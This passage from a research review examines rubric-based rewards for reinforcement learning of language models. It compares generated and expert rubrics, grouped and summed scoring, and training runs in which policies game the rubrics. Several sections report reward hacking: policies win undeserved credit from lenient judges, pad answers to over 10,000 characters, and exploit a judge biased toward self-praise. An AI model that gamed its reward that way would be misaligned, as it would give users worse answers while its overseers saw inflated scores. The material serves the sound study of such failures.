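| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Rubrics generated from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in every case. Showing the rubric writer eight sample responses recovered most of the loss, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench did better than it had without a rubric. Ties may explain part of the harm, since a rubric that both responses satisfy does not identify a winner. In training, a tie would do less harm than a wrong preference.

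The paper also gives a mathematical condition for a rubric to help. Let $\mu_k$ be the edge of criterion $k$, meaning how much more often it favors the better response than the worse one. Let $w$ be the vector of weights and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the criteria's errors. If every edge is positive, and $\Sigma$ is the same whichever response is better, then

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

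Adding criteria with positive edges makes the numerator larger and the bound tighter. A criterion that usually favors the worse response breaks the assumption and cancels out useful ones. For example, five independent criteria that are each right 60% of the time pick the better response by majority vote 68% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time, which is worse than using any one of them alone.

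Overlapping criteria add little because their errors are correlated. Ten equally good criteria whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduce noise only as much as 1.8 independent ones. A long generated rubric that states the same requirement in several ways may therefore be little better than a short one.

Whether a generated rubric helps also depends on how good the judge is without it. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five judges on the RubricBench pairs. The judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with rubrics they wrote themselves. Two improved and three got worse. GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.1% to 51.8%, although it had improved in the original RubricBench experiment, where it started from 40.2%. The difference in starting scores suggests that generated rubrics can look useful because the judge was poorly set up in the test without a rubric.

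On three more general tests of preference judgments, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% accuracy without a rubric and 78.5% with a rubric it wrote itself. A judge that already compares responses well seems to lose accuracy when it has to follow a mediocre rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, by contrast, training with rubrics produced a better policy than training with a simple rating, even when the rubrics were written without a reference answer. The judge there rated each response separately, which may be harder than comparing two.

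Sun and colleagues then replaced the generated rubrics with a shared bank of criteria. A model looked at pairs of responses that people had ranked and proposed criteria that separated the better response from the worse. A small network learned which criteria suit which prompts, and the method learned a weight for each criterion. For a new prompt, the method picks six criteria from the bank without seeing any responses. GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench with these criteria, compared with 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it generated itself.

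The bank is a compromise between general and per-prompt rubrics because its criteria are fixed but the selection changes with the prompt. It held about 1,000 criteria, but only 86 were active by the end of training, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. Giving the six criteria equal weights instead of learned ones lowered accuracy substantially, to 64.3%. The bank scored 83.8% on safety, below the 92.5% for human rubrics.

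This is the best evidence that criteria reused across prompts can compete with criteria people write for each one. But Sun and colleagues learned the bank from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that is also one of RubricBench's sources. They removed examples with overlapping text, but the remaining prompts and preferences may still be similar to RubricBench's. They also did not train a policy with the bank.

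### Improving the response

A rubric can give the better of two existing responses a higher score without being a good reward to train on. Suppose a capable model tends to pass both a generated rubric and an expert one, while a weak model tends to fail both. Scores on the two rubrics will then correlate even if the rubrics have no criteria in common. Changing a response to satisfy the generated rubric might not raise its expert score.

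Skalnes and colleagues tested this directly with a method they call interventional transfer. They took 105 HealthBench prompts with their physician-written rubrics and had GPT-5.6-Terra answer each one. Three other models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5, each wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then revised its response with the smallest changes needed to pass every criterion in a generated rubric. Finally, a judge graded the original and revised responses on the physicians' rubric. The measure is

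$$Q = \frac{\text{physician criteria passed after} - \text{physician criteria passed before}}{\text{physician criteria failed before}}$$

A value of 1 means that the revision fixed everything the physicians' rubric had found lacking, and 0 means no net improvement.

Revising responses to pass Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics did not raise their scores on the physicians' rubrics. Revising them to pass Opus-5's rubrics produced a gain of 11%, or about one criterion for every ten that the response had failed. The gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics was between these two and not clearly different from zero. Yet the three models looked about equally good on four older measures, including the correlation between scores on generated and physician rubrics, with all scores between 0.3 and 0.75.

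Revising a response to pass a generated rubric also made it 46% longer on average, compared with 23% for a physician's rubric. In this experiment, then, the physicians had not asked for most of the text added to pass the generated rubrics.

To see which criteria were responsible, Skalnes and colleagues revised the original response for one generated criterion at a time. Revising it to meet a criterion it had failed had no effect on any physician criterion in 82–87% of cases, compared with 47–57% for revising it to fail a criterion it had passed. The generated rubrics therefore overlapped with the physicians' mostly on things the response already did. This is a problem for training because the policy learns only from criteria that some of its responses fail, and these were the least relevant to the physicians' rubrics.

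The reverse test gave a similar result. When GPT-5.6-Terra revised its responses to pass the physicians' rubrics, scores on the generated rubrics hardly rose. A policy trained on the generated rubrics might therefore earn almost no extra reward for improving in the ways physicians wanted.

Generated rubrics were much better at detecting when responses got worse. When GPT-5.6-Terra revised its responses to fail a generated rubric, they also failed 55–70% of the physician criteria they had previously passed. Part of this loss may be because the revisions shortened responses to an average of 42% of their original length. Still, the result suggests that generated rubrics could help detect when a policy is getting worse, even if they are poor targets for improvement.

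The experiment is a limited guide to training. Each response was revised once, whereas a policy in training tries many responses and learns from thousands of prompts. GPT-5.6-Terra is also far stronger than the small policies in most rubric experiments. A weak policy still fails basic requirements that both kinds of rubric include, which may be why Gunjal and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy improved with generated rubrics. If so, the benefit of generated rubrics should shrink as policies get better. The three models also wrote their rubrics without the reference answers that had raised scores in that earlier work. A generated criterion that didn't change scores on the physicians' rubric could still be useful if it covered something the physicians had overlooked.

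### What each error does in training

Aich and colleagues list nine ways a rubric can fail, including vague wording, overly rigid requirements, missing criteria and badly chosen weights. The table describes what a policy learns from the most important errors and how prone a general rubric is to them.

| Error | What the policy learns | In a general rubric |
|---|---|---|
| False criterion | To repeat the mistake | Easier to find, but affects every prompt |
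| Unnecessary criterion | To add padding | Occurs when an item does not suit the prompt |
| Too rigid | To avoid other good answers | Occurs mainly in rules about style and format |
| Missing criterion | Nothing, so the fault costs no reward | Unavoidable for facts specific to one prompt |
| Vague criterion | To do whatever the judge tends to credit | Common |

A false criterion does the most direct harm. The savings rubric gives a higher reward for inventing an interest rate than for asking what it is. If the policy tries both, the update makes inventing a rate more likely, and the behavior may spread to other prompts with missing information.

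Filtering for criteria that separate responses does not solve this. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRubric* that a criterion can separate responses while demanding something the task does not support. The savings rubric, for example, would pass the filter if half the responses invented a rate and half asked for one.

An unnecessary criterion often rewards a response for mentioning something extra, which is easiest to do by adding a sentence. One such criterion does little damage, but generated rubrics can contain many. About 73% of the criteria in OpenRubric's lists matched nothing in the human rubric. Even if most of those are reasonable, a policy can earn much of its reward by covering side issues.

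Overly rigid criteria often come from treating one good answer as the only one. *Rubricon* found that extra criteria written by comparing responses with an expert's answer tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements. A policy trained on these criteria would learn to avoid equally good alternatives.

If a rubric omits a criterion, the policy can commit the fault that criterion would have penalized without losing any reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a generated rubric checks only whether the response names the right capital, so a response that names it but gets another fact wrong still earns full marks. The omission does more harm when the fault helps to satisfy the remaining criteria, as when Zhang and colleagues' shopping assistant invented product identifiers.

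Grouping sound criteria into one item can also weaken them. Some items in HealthBench Professional give full points for meeting "at least one of the following" requirements, so a policy earns no extra reward for meeting more than one. Dixit and Hosseini split these items into separate criteria and graded the same responses again. Scores fell by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations, although the ranking of six models did not change. Sometimes meeting one requirement is enough, so the original scoring is not always wrong.

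Weights can be wrong even when every criterion is right. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five experts, decided which criteria were essential, so the experts who wrote the rubrics may have been right in some cases. Aich and colleagues also calculated that, on average across 60 expert rubrics, a response could miss the essential criterion with the lowest weight and keep 95% of its score.

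A general rubric could have handled both RubricBench examples with one extra line, such as "says so when a request is impossible or lacks necessary information". The rubric would still miss specific facts, such as the advice about the umbilical cord. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, the true standard of quality could be one that has zero correlation with the list's scores. The proof covers every conceivable standard, including ones nobody holds, so it does not show how much a carefully chosen list misses in practice.

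## What policies exploit when trained on per-prompt rubrics

Inspecting a rubric can reveal its flaws, but only a training run shows which of them a policy will exploit. In a May 2026 paper, Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on per-prompt rubrics. With a weak judge, the policy earned more and more credit for criteria it had not met. With a strong judge, it met more criteria, but strong judges that could not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this result with what the rubrics leave out, while a September 2026 paper attributes it to the weighted sum.

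### Undeserved credit

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on rubrics from RubricHub for 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. The training judge and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers on the same rubrics.

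A judge can score higher than the panel just because it is generous to every response. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at what changed between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and the next. A criterion is newly credited at checkpoint $t$ if the training judge marks it as met there but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject:

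$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t \cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of newly credited criteria across all the test prompts, $B_t$ is the set that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Domain | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
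|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the initial 39% is probably noise, since GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes on any set of responses, and some will appear at one checkpoint but not the one before. The rise is harder to dismiss, although a share can grow simply because real improvements are running out. In the medical run, the policy also stopped improving. The panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The exploitation rate rose by a similar amount, about 25 points, for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

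The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. When medical and science experts graded a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them about as well as the panel members did, so some of the panel's rejections are probably wrong. But the rates also leave out every case in which only one or two panel members reject the credit.

Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in this training, show a similar pattern. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. The score of the policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The policy trained with the weak judge still finished 6.3 points above its starting score, so exploitation reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it.

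### Three families of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 explained each one in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into families. The examples in the table use the sodium bicarbonate question from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with a criterion that requires a response to recommend about 150 mEq and explain why the first dose is only partial.

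| Family | Share of cases | Example of a response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: the response meets only some parts of the criterion | 36.0% | Gives the dose but no explanation |
| Implicit as explicit: the judge fills in something the response never states | 34.6% | Gives the dose and advises caution, from which the judge infers the explanation |
| Imprecise verification: the judge accepts a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% | Discusses bicarbonate dosing in general |

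The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the other judge. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

*MetaRubric* tests directly whether judges still give credit when a response lacks the content a criterion requires. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses to remove everything that satisfied one criterion, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but GPT-4o-mini's verdicts evidently depended very little on the required content. In one example, a criterion required the response to ask where the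 patient lives, and a judge gave credit to a response that said only that guidelines differ by region.

Using three leading models to check for such errors throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also propose a warning sign that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions, sample ten responses to each prompt, and calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

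$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log p(o \mid x) - \log p(o \mid x, \mathcal{R})\big]$$

Here $o$ is a sampled response, $x$ is the prompt, $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric, and the log-probabilities are averages per token. The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. A trainer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop, which GPT-4o-mini's own score did not indicate.

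In the same experiment, before any training, the model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when its instructions included the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a model can easily earn credit by copying a visible checklist. Still, the model could already write much of what the criteria required, but without the rubric its prompt didn't specify which points would be checked. A policy can then raise its score by covering more points. In medicine, responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one.

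### Higher scores for worse answers

A higher score should mean a better answer if the rubric describes a good answer and the judge applies it well. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

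The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the average ratings, including those from a repeat of the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
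| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The instructions for these judges favor short answers to some extent. They tell the judge to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, so a long answer loses more points than a short one with the same proportion of errors. More false medical claims still harm the reader, but the 78.4% figure reflects a standard that penalizes length, and a judge with different instructions might have been less severe.

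Training with a stronger judge reduced the decline in quality. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. Among the 718 prompts on which both kinds of judging produced a winner, the trained model won on 68% under the rubric, and the original won on 57% under the rubric-free judges.

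### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the policy got worse because the rubrics specify much of what to include and little of what to avoid. A writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading, padded or subtly false. This is why, as noted earlier, presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%.

The rubrics mostly rewarded presence-based criteria, and the weighted share of these that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% with training. The share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria that call for a safety disclaimer, which a stock sentence can often satisfy. The share for constraints, such as a ban on made-up eligibility rules, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

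To check whether these changes go together, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different checkpoints. Responses that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation between meeting these criteria and the proportion of incorrect claims was almost exactly zero, so these responses contained more errors because they said more, not because they were less careful.

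The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say. They did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each configuration only once. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria. But physicians wrote those rubrics and the policy hadn't trained on them, so the balance may not be the reason. Zhang and colleagues came closer to a causal test in their shopping-assistant experiment, where they added five general criteria and the errors those criteria targeted fell sharply.

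### The weighted sum as the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a similar reversal and attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets points on some criteria make up for failing others. A policy will learn to meet several other criteria instead of the most important one if that takes less skill.

After Qwen3-4B was trained on RubricHub's medical prompts, its score on the HealthBench criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria that physicians share across conversations fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came within the first 50 steps. Average response length grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria that applied, one of which is to avoid a referral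 so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The size of the fall depends on the evaluator. Scores on the consensus criteria fell by 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main evaluator, but by only 8.2 when graded by a model from the same family as the training judge. When shown no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also preferred the original model's medical answers in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

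As an example of compensation, suppose a user reports crushing chest pain and the rubric has five equally weighted criteria. The key criterion is that the response tells the user to call an ambulance now. Two more support that decision by requiring the response to explain the urgency and say what to do until help arrives. The other two cover extras, a list of possible causes and advice on diet. A grouped reward puts the first three criteria in one group worth 0.6 and the extras in another worth 0.4, and it gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

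| Answer | Criteria met | Sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both supports and both extras | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | The decision and both supports | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | The decision and one support | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum ranks A above B, even though A never tells the user to call an ambulance. Grouping ranks B above A. But grouping gives C nothing, although C is a better answer than A for someone having a heart attack, because a strict group penalizes a missing explanation as much as a missing decision.

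Giving the decision more weight than all the extras combined could also put B ahead of A. Here that means more than twice the weight of any other criterion, and with twenty extras it would mean more than twenty times.

### Regrouping the same criteria

The method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, applies this kind of grouping to whole rubrics. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, such as emergency advice, diagnosis and examination. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 when the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the total weight of the group, the reward is

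$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

This changes how much the policy gains by getting better at one criterion. In the chest-pain example, meeting a criterion always adds 0.2 when the reward is a sum. With grouping, explaining the urgency adds 0.6 if the response already meets the other two criteria in the decision group and nothing if it doesn't, so a policy can no longer earn reward for meeting only part of a group.

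The language model rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per group. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the response fail the whole group, whatever else it contains. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups. A response fails the group on urgent care if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

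That group has a weight of 59 out of 233, so a response can fail it and still earn 75% of the reward. The group scores are added together, so a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another.

The experiments compare ProRubric with changes to other parts of the training. Each trained result in the table is an average over three runs.

| Training reward | Consensus score | Specific score |
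|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
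| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed the consensus score, so length alone doesn't explain why the score fell. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored most of the score, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the drop. The two runs used the same prompts and identically worded criteria, so this is good evidence that how verdicts are combined matters.

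The test of weights is less conclusive because it only tripled the weight of critical criteria. The medical rubrics have around 30 items each, and the chest-pain arithmetic suggests that the decision might need far more than triple weight.

The improvement also doesn't depend on conjunctive groups. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one overall rating worked as well as ProRubric. This is the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had already found better than a sum. A version of ProRubric that gives partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on the consensus criteria, close to the strict version's 36.8. None of these rewards adds a fixed amount for each criterion.

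ProRubric recovers only 38% of the loss and leaves the policy 17 points below the original model on the consensus criteria. The policy's responses still average 9,800 characters. Adding correct but unrequested material still increases the reward, because it can help satisfy another group of criteria.

A test on unmodified and edited answers before any training helps explain why the remedy is partial. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With ProRubric, a bare mention gained only 2.2 points, and recommending a needless test, which the summed reward did not penalize, lost 5.8. But deleting the key recommendation still lost only 2.2 points, so ProRubric is better at discouraging padding than at discouraging the omission of key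 advice.

### Softer ways to combine criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, make a separate case against the plain sum. They argue that some criteria deserve credit only if another holds. Praise for using evidence well, for instance, means little if the evidence is false. Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark such dependencies and then discounts a criterion when its prerequisite is missing:

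$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of its prerequisites, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ fails. For a strong prerequisite, the share is 0.2. If the ambulance call is a strong prerequisite for its two supports, answer B scores highest at 0.6, followed by A at 0.48 and C at 0.4. C keeps the credit that strict grouping would remove.

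With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the plain sum averaged 66.4 on three benchmarks for health, writing and law, and GEAR averaged 72.6. Hard gating, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, averaged 64.0. The three methods ranked in the same order with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The plain sum can therefore be improved, but a rule that is too strict may do more harm than letting other criteria make up for a failed prerequisite, especially when the judge makes mistakes.

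*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the strict rule only to essential criteria, so a response that fails any of them gets zero reward. If the ambulance call is the only essential criterion in the chest-pain example, A scores 0, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.4. This is the only one of these rules that ranks both B and C above A, but it depends on labelling the essential criteria correctly.

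*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, tried different weights and hierarchies, and found no consistent improvement. This seems to contradict the points above, but the paper tested evaluation, where no policy learns to exploit the formula. A sum may rank ordinary responses well enough but fail once training has produced many responses that miss the decision and cover everything else. The paper also compared different kinds of averaging and did not test strict groups.

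### Where training did not cause a collapse

If summing alone caused the damage, every domain should suffer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate policies for four domains and scored them on the same four general criteria: whether a response answers the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how often judges without a rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with a sum, excluding ties.

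| Domain | Change with sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers original | GPT-5.6-luna prefers original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved under the same kind of sum, and both judges almost always preferred the trained model. Dialogue got worse on the general criteria but not in the judges' overall preferences. In science the two judges disagreed almost completely. The trained model's answers were more complete and less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently favored the extra material despite the added length.

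The content of the criteria explains part of this pattern. In medicine, merely mentioning an item earned 32% as much reward as adding real but unrequested substance. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, a mention alone earned nothing. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered only about 3 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The improvement in writing remains unexplained.

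Summing therefore seems to do serious damage only when the criteria offer easy ways to earn credit. This links the two explanations, because a list made up mostly of things to mention supplies the easy credit, and summing lets that credit offset what the policy failed to earn on the decision. ProRubric's failure clauses also add prohibitions that the original rubrics lacked, so part of its gain may come from covering what those rubrics missed.

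### How much of this is specific to per-prompt rubrics

General rubrics can also sum the scores for their criteria, which lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. In the job-offer example, the email with the invented rival offer still scored 0.80 on the general rubric because it met the other four criteria. How much a response can make up this way depends more on the number of criteria than on whether they are written for one prompt or for all prompts. With equal weights, failing one criterion removes 20% of the reward on a list of five and about 3% on a list of thirty. General rubrics are often short, which gives them some protection, but a general rubric with 60 criteria would have less protection than most per-prompt rubrics.

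Judge errors can also occur with any rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately biased the judge by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good responses. On HealthBench, training without the added bias raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bias toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus did not depend on the rubric's content, so a general rubric would not have prevented this.

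Some of the criteria that policies exploit in per-prompt rubrics are general. *Rubric Dropout* notes that generated rubrics often repeat stock items such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt with the same tidy layout. In its medical run, a stronger judge's score peaked near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. This suggests that a rubric with only such items could be easier to exploit than one that also checks specific facts.

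The imbalance between presence and absence is more closely tied to per-prompt rubrics. Their main advantage is that they can name the facts an answer needs, which produces criteria that check for presence. But rubric writers can also add prohibitions, which carry more than twice as large a share of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics as in RubricHub's generated ones.

The policy was trained on specific criteria, and its score fell on the consensus criteria, which recur across conversations as a general rubric's criteria do. A policy trained on the consensus criteria might lose specific facts in the same way, so the fall does not show that general rubrics work better as rewards. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a policy on a general rubric alone.

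The closest experiment adds one general criterion to every per-prompt rubric, requiring the response to answer what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping all the criteria, and the specific score did not fall. Adding it to ProRubric raised the consensus score from 36.8 to 43.1. The criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total reward, depending on the number of groups, and it covers nearly the same things as the consensus criteria.

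The training judge also applied this criterion unevenly. It marked 54% of the original model's answers as failing. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 82%, but deleting their key sentence raised it only to 57%. The criterion therefore helped the judge notice padding much more than a missing decision. Average length fell only from 11,700 to 10,600 characters in the run with the weighted sum, so the higher consensus score can't be due to brevity alone.

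## Training runs that compare the two directly

The fairest comparison trains the same starting model twice with the same prompts, optimizer and judge, and changes only the criteria. Five papers come close to this. In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, the two single-list runs performed about equally well. In the other four papers, the best per-prompt run beat the general one overall, but something besides the criteria differed in each case. Most often, the rubric writer had seen an answer or a document that the judge in the general run had not.

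### Four fixed criteria in medicine and science

In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues report results for a general rubric, a method they call RaR-Predefined. Every prompt gets the same four equally weighted criteria: the response is correct, answers all essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. The policy, training prompts and judge are the same as in the per-prompt runs.

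| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| One rating against a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| General rubric, summed | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Per-prompt rubrics by o3-mini, summed | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Per-prompt rubrics by GPT-4o, summed | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Per-prompt rubrics by o3-mini, one rating | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Per-prompt rubrics by GPT-4o, one rating | 31.9% | 36.6% |

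The general rubric did no better on HealthBench than having no rubric. Its largest deficit was 7.2 points, against a per-prompt run in which the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave one rating. The general run added up separate verdicts instead. The per-prompt runs that also did this are a closer comparison, and they beat the general run by 0.9 points with o3-mini's rubrics and by 5.1 with GPT-4o's.

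With o3-mini's rubrics, replacing the sum with a single rating added 5.5 points, about six times as much as replacing the general criteria with per-prompt ones. With GPT-4o's rubrics, the same change added 2.1 points. The experiment didn't include the general rubric with a single rating, so part of its lower score may come from the sum.

On GPQA-Diamond, the general-rubric run scored higher than both summed per-prompt runs. This is weak evidence that the general rubric works better, because repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by 2 to 5 points.

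A second test used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training. Training with the general rubric produced a score of 29.0%, compared with 37.2% for per-prompt rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues say the judge gave one overall rating based on the whole rubric in this test, so adding up scores for separate criteria should not explain the gap. Two other differences remain: the model that wrote the per-prompt rubrics saw reference answers, and the training prompts came from the same benchmark as the test.

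### The same questions with four rewards

The ARES experiment, from May 2026, covers more subjects. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base four times on their 100,000 generated questions, changing only the reward. In one run the judge scored each response without a rubric. In another it applied generic criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. A third run rewarded similarity to the reference answer, and the fourth used the per-prompt rubrics.

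| Test | No rubric | General rubric | Reference answer | Per-prompt rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.0 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 33.5 | 34.8 | 29.9 | 34.8 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 62.2 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 63.2 |
| HealthBench | 44.4 | 46.0 | 50.1 | 41.5 |
| WritingBench | 38.8 | 39.2 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | 34.2 | 45.7 | 10.5 | 54.9 |
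| Average | 49.53 | 51.79 | 46.25 | 52.69 |
| Average without IFEval | 52.08 | 52.81 | 52.20 | 52.32 |

Training with per-prompt rubrics gives an average score 0.9 points higher than training with the general rubric, entirely because of IFEval. Without IFEval, the general rubric is ahead by half a point, and the average scores for all four rewards, including the one with no rubric, are within a point of one another.

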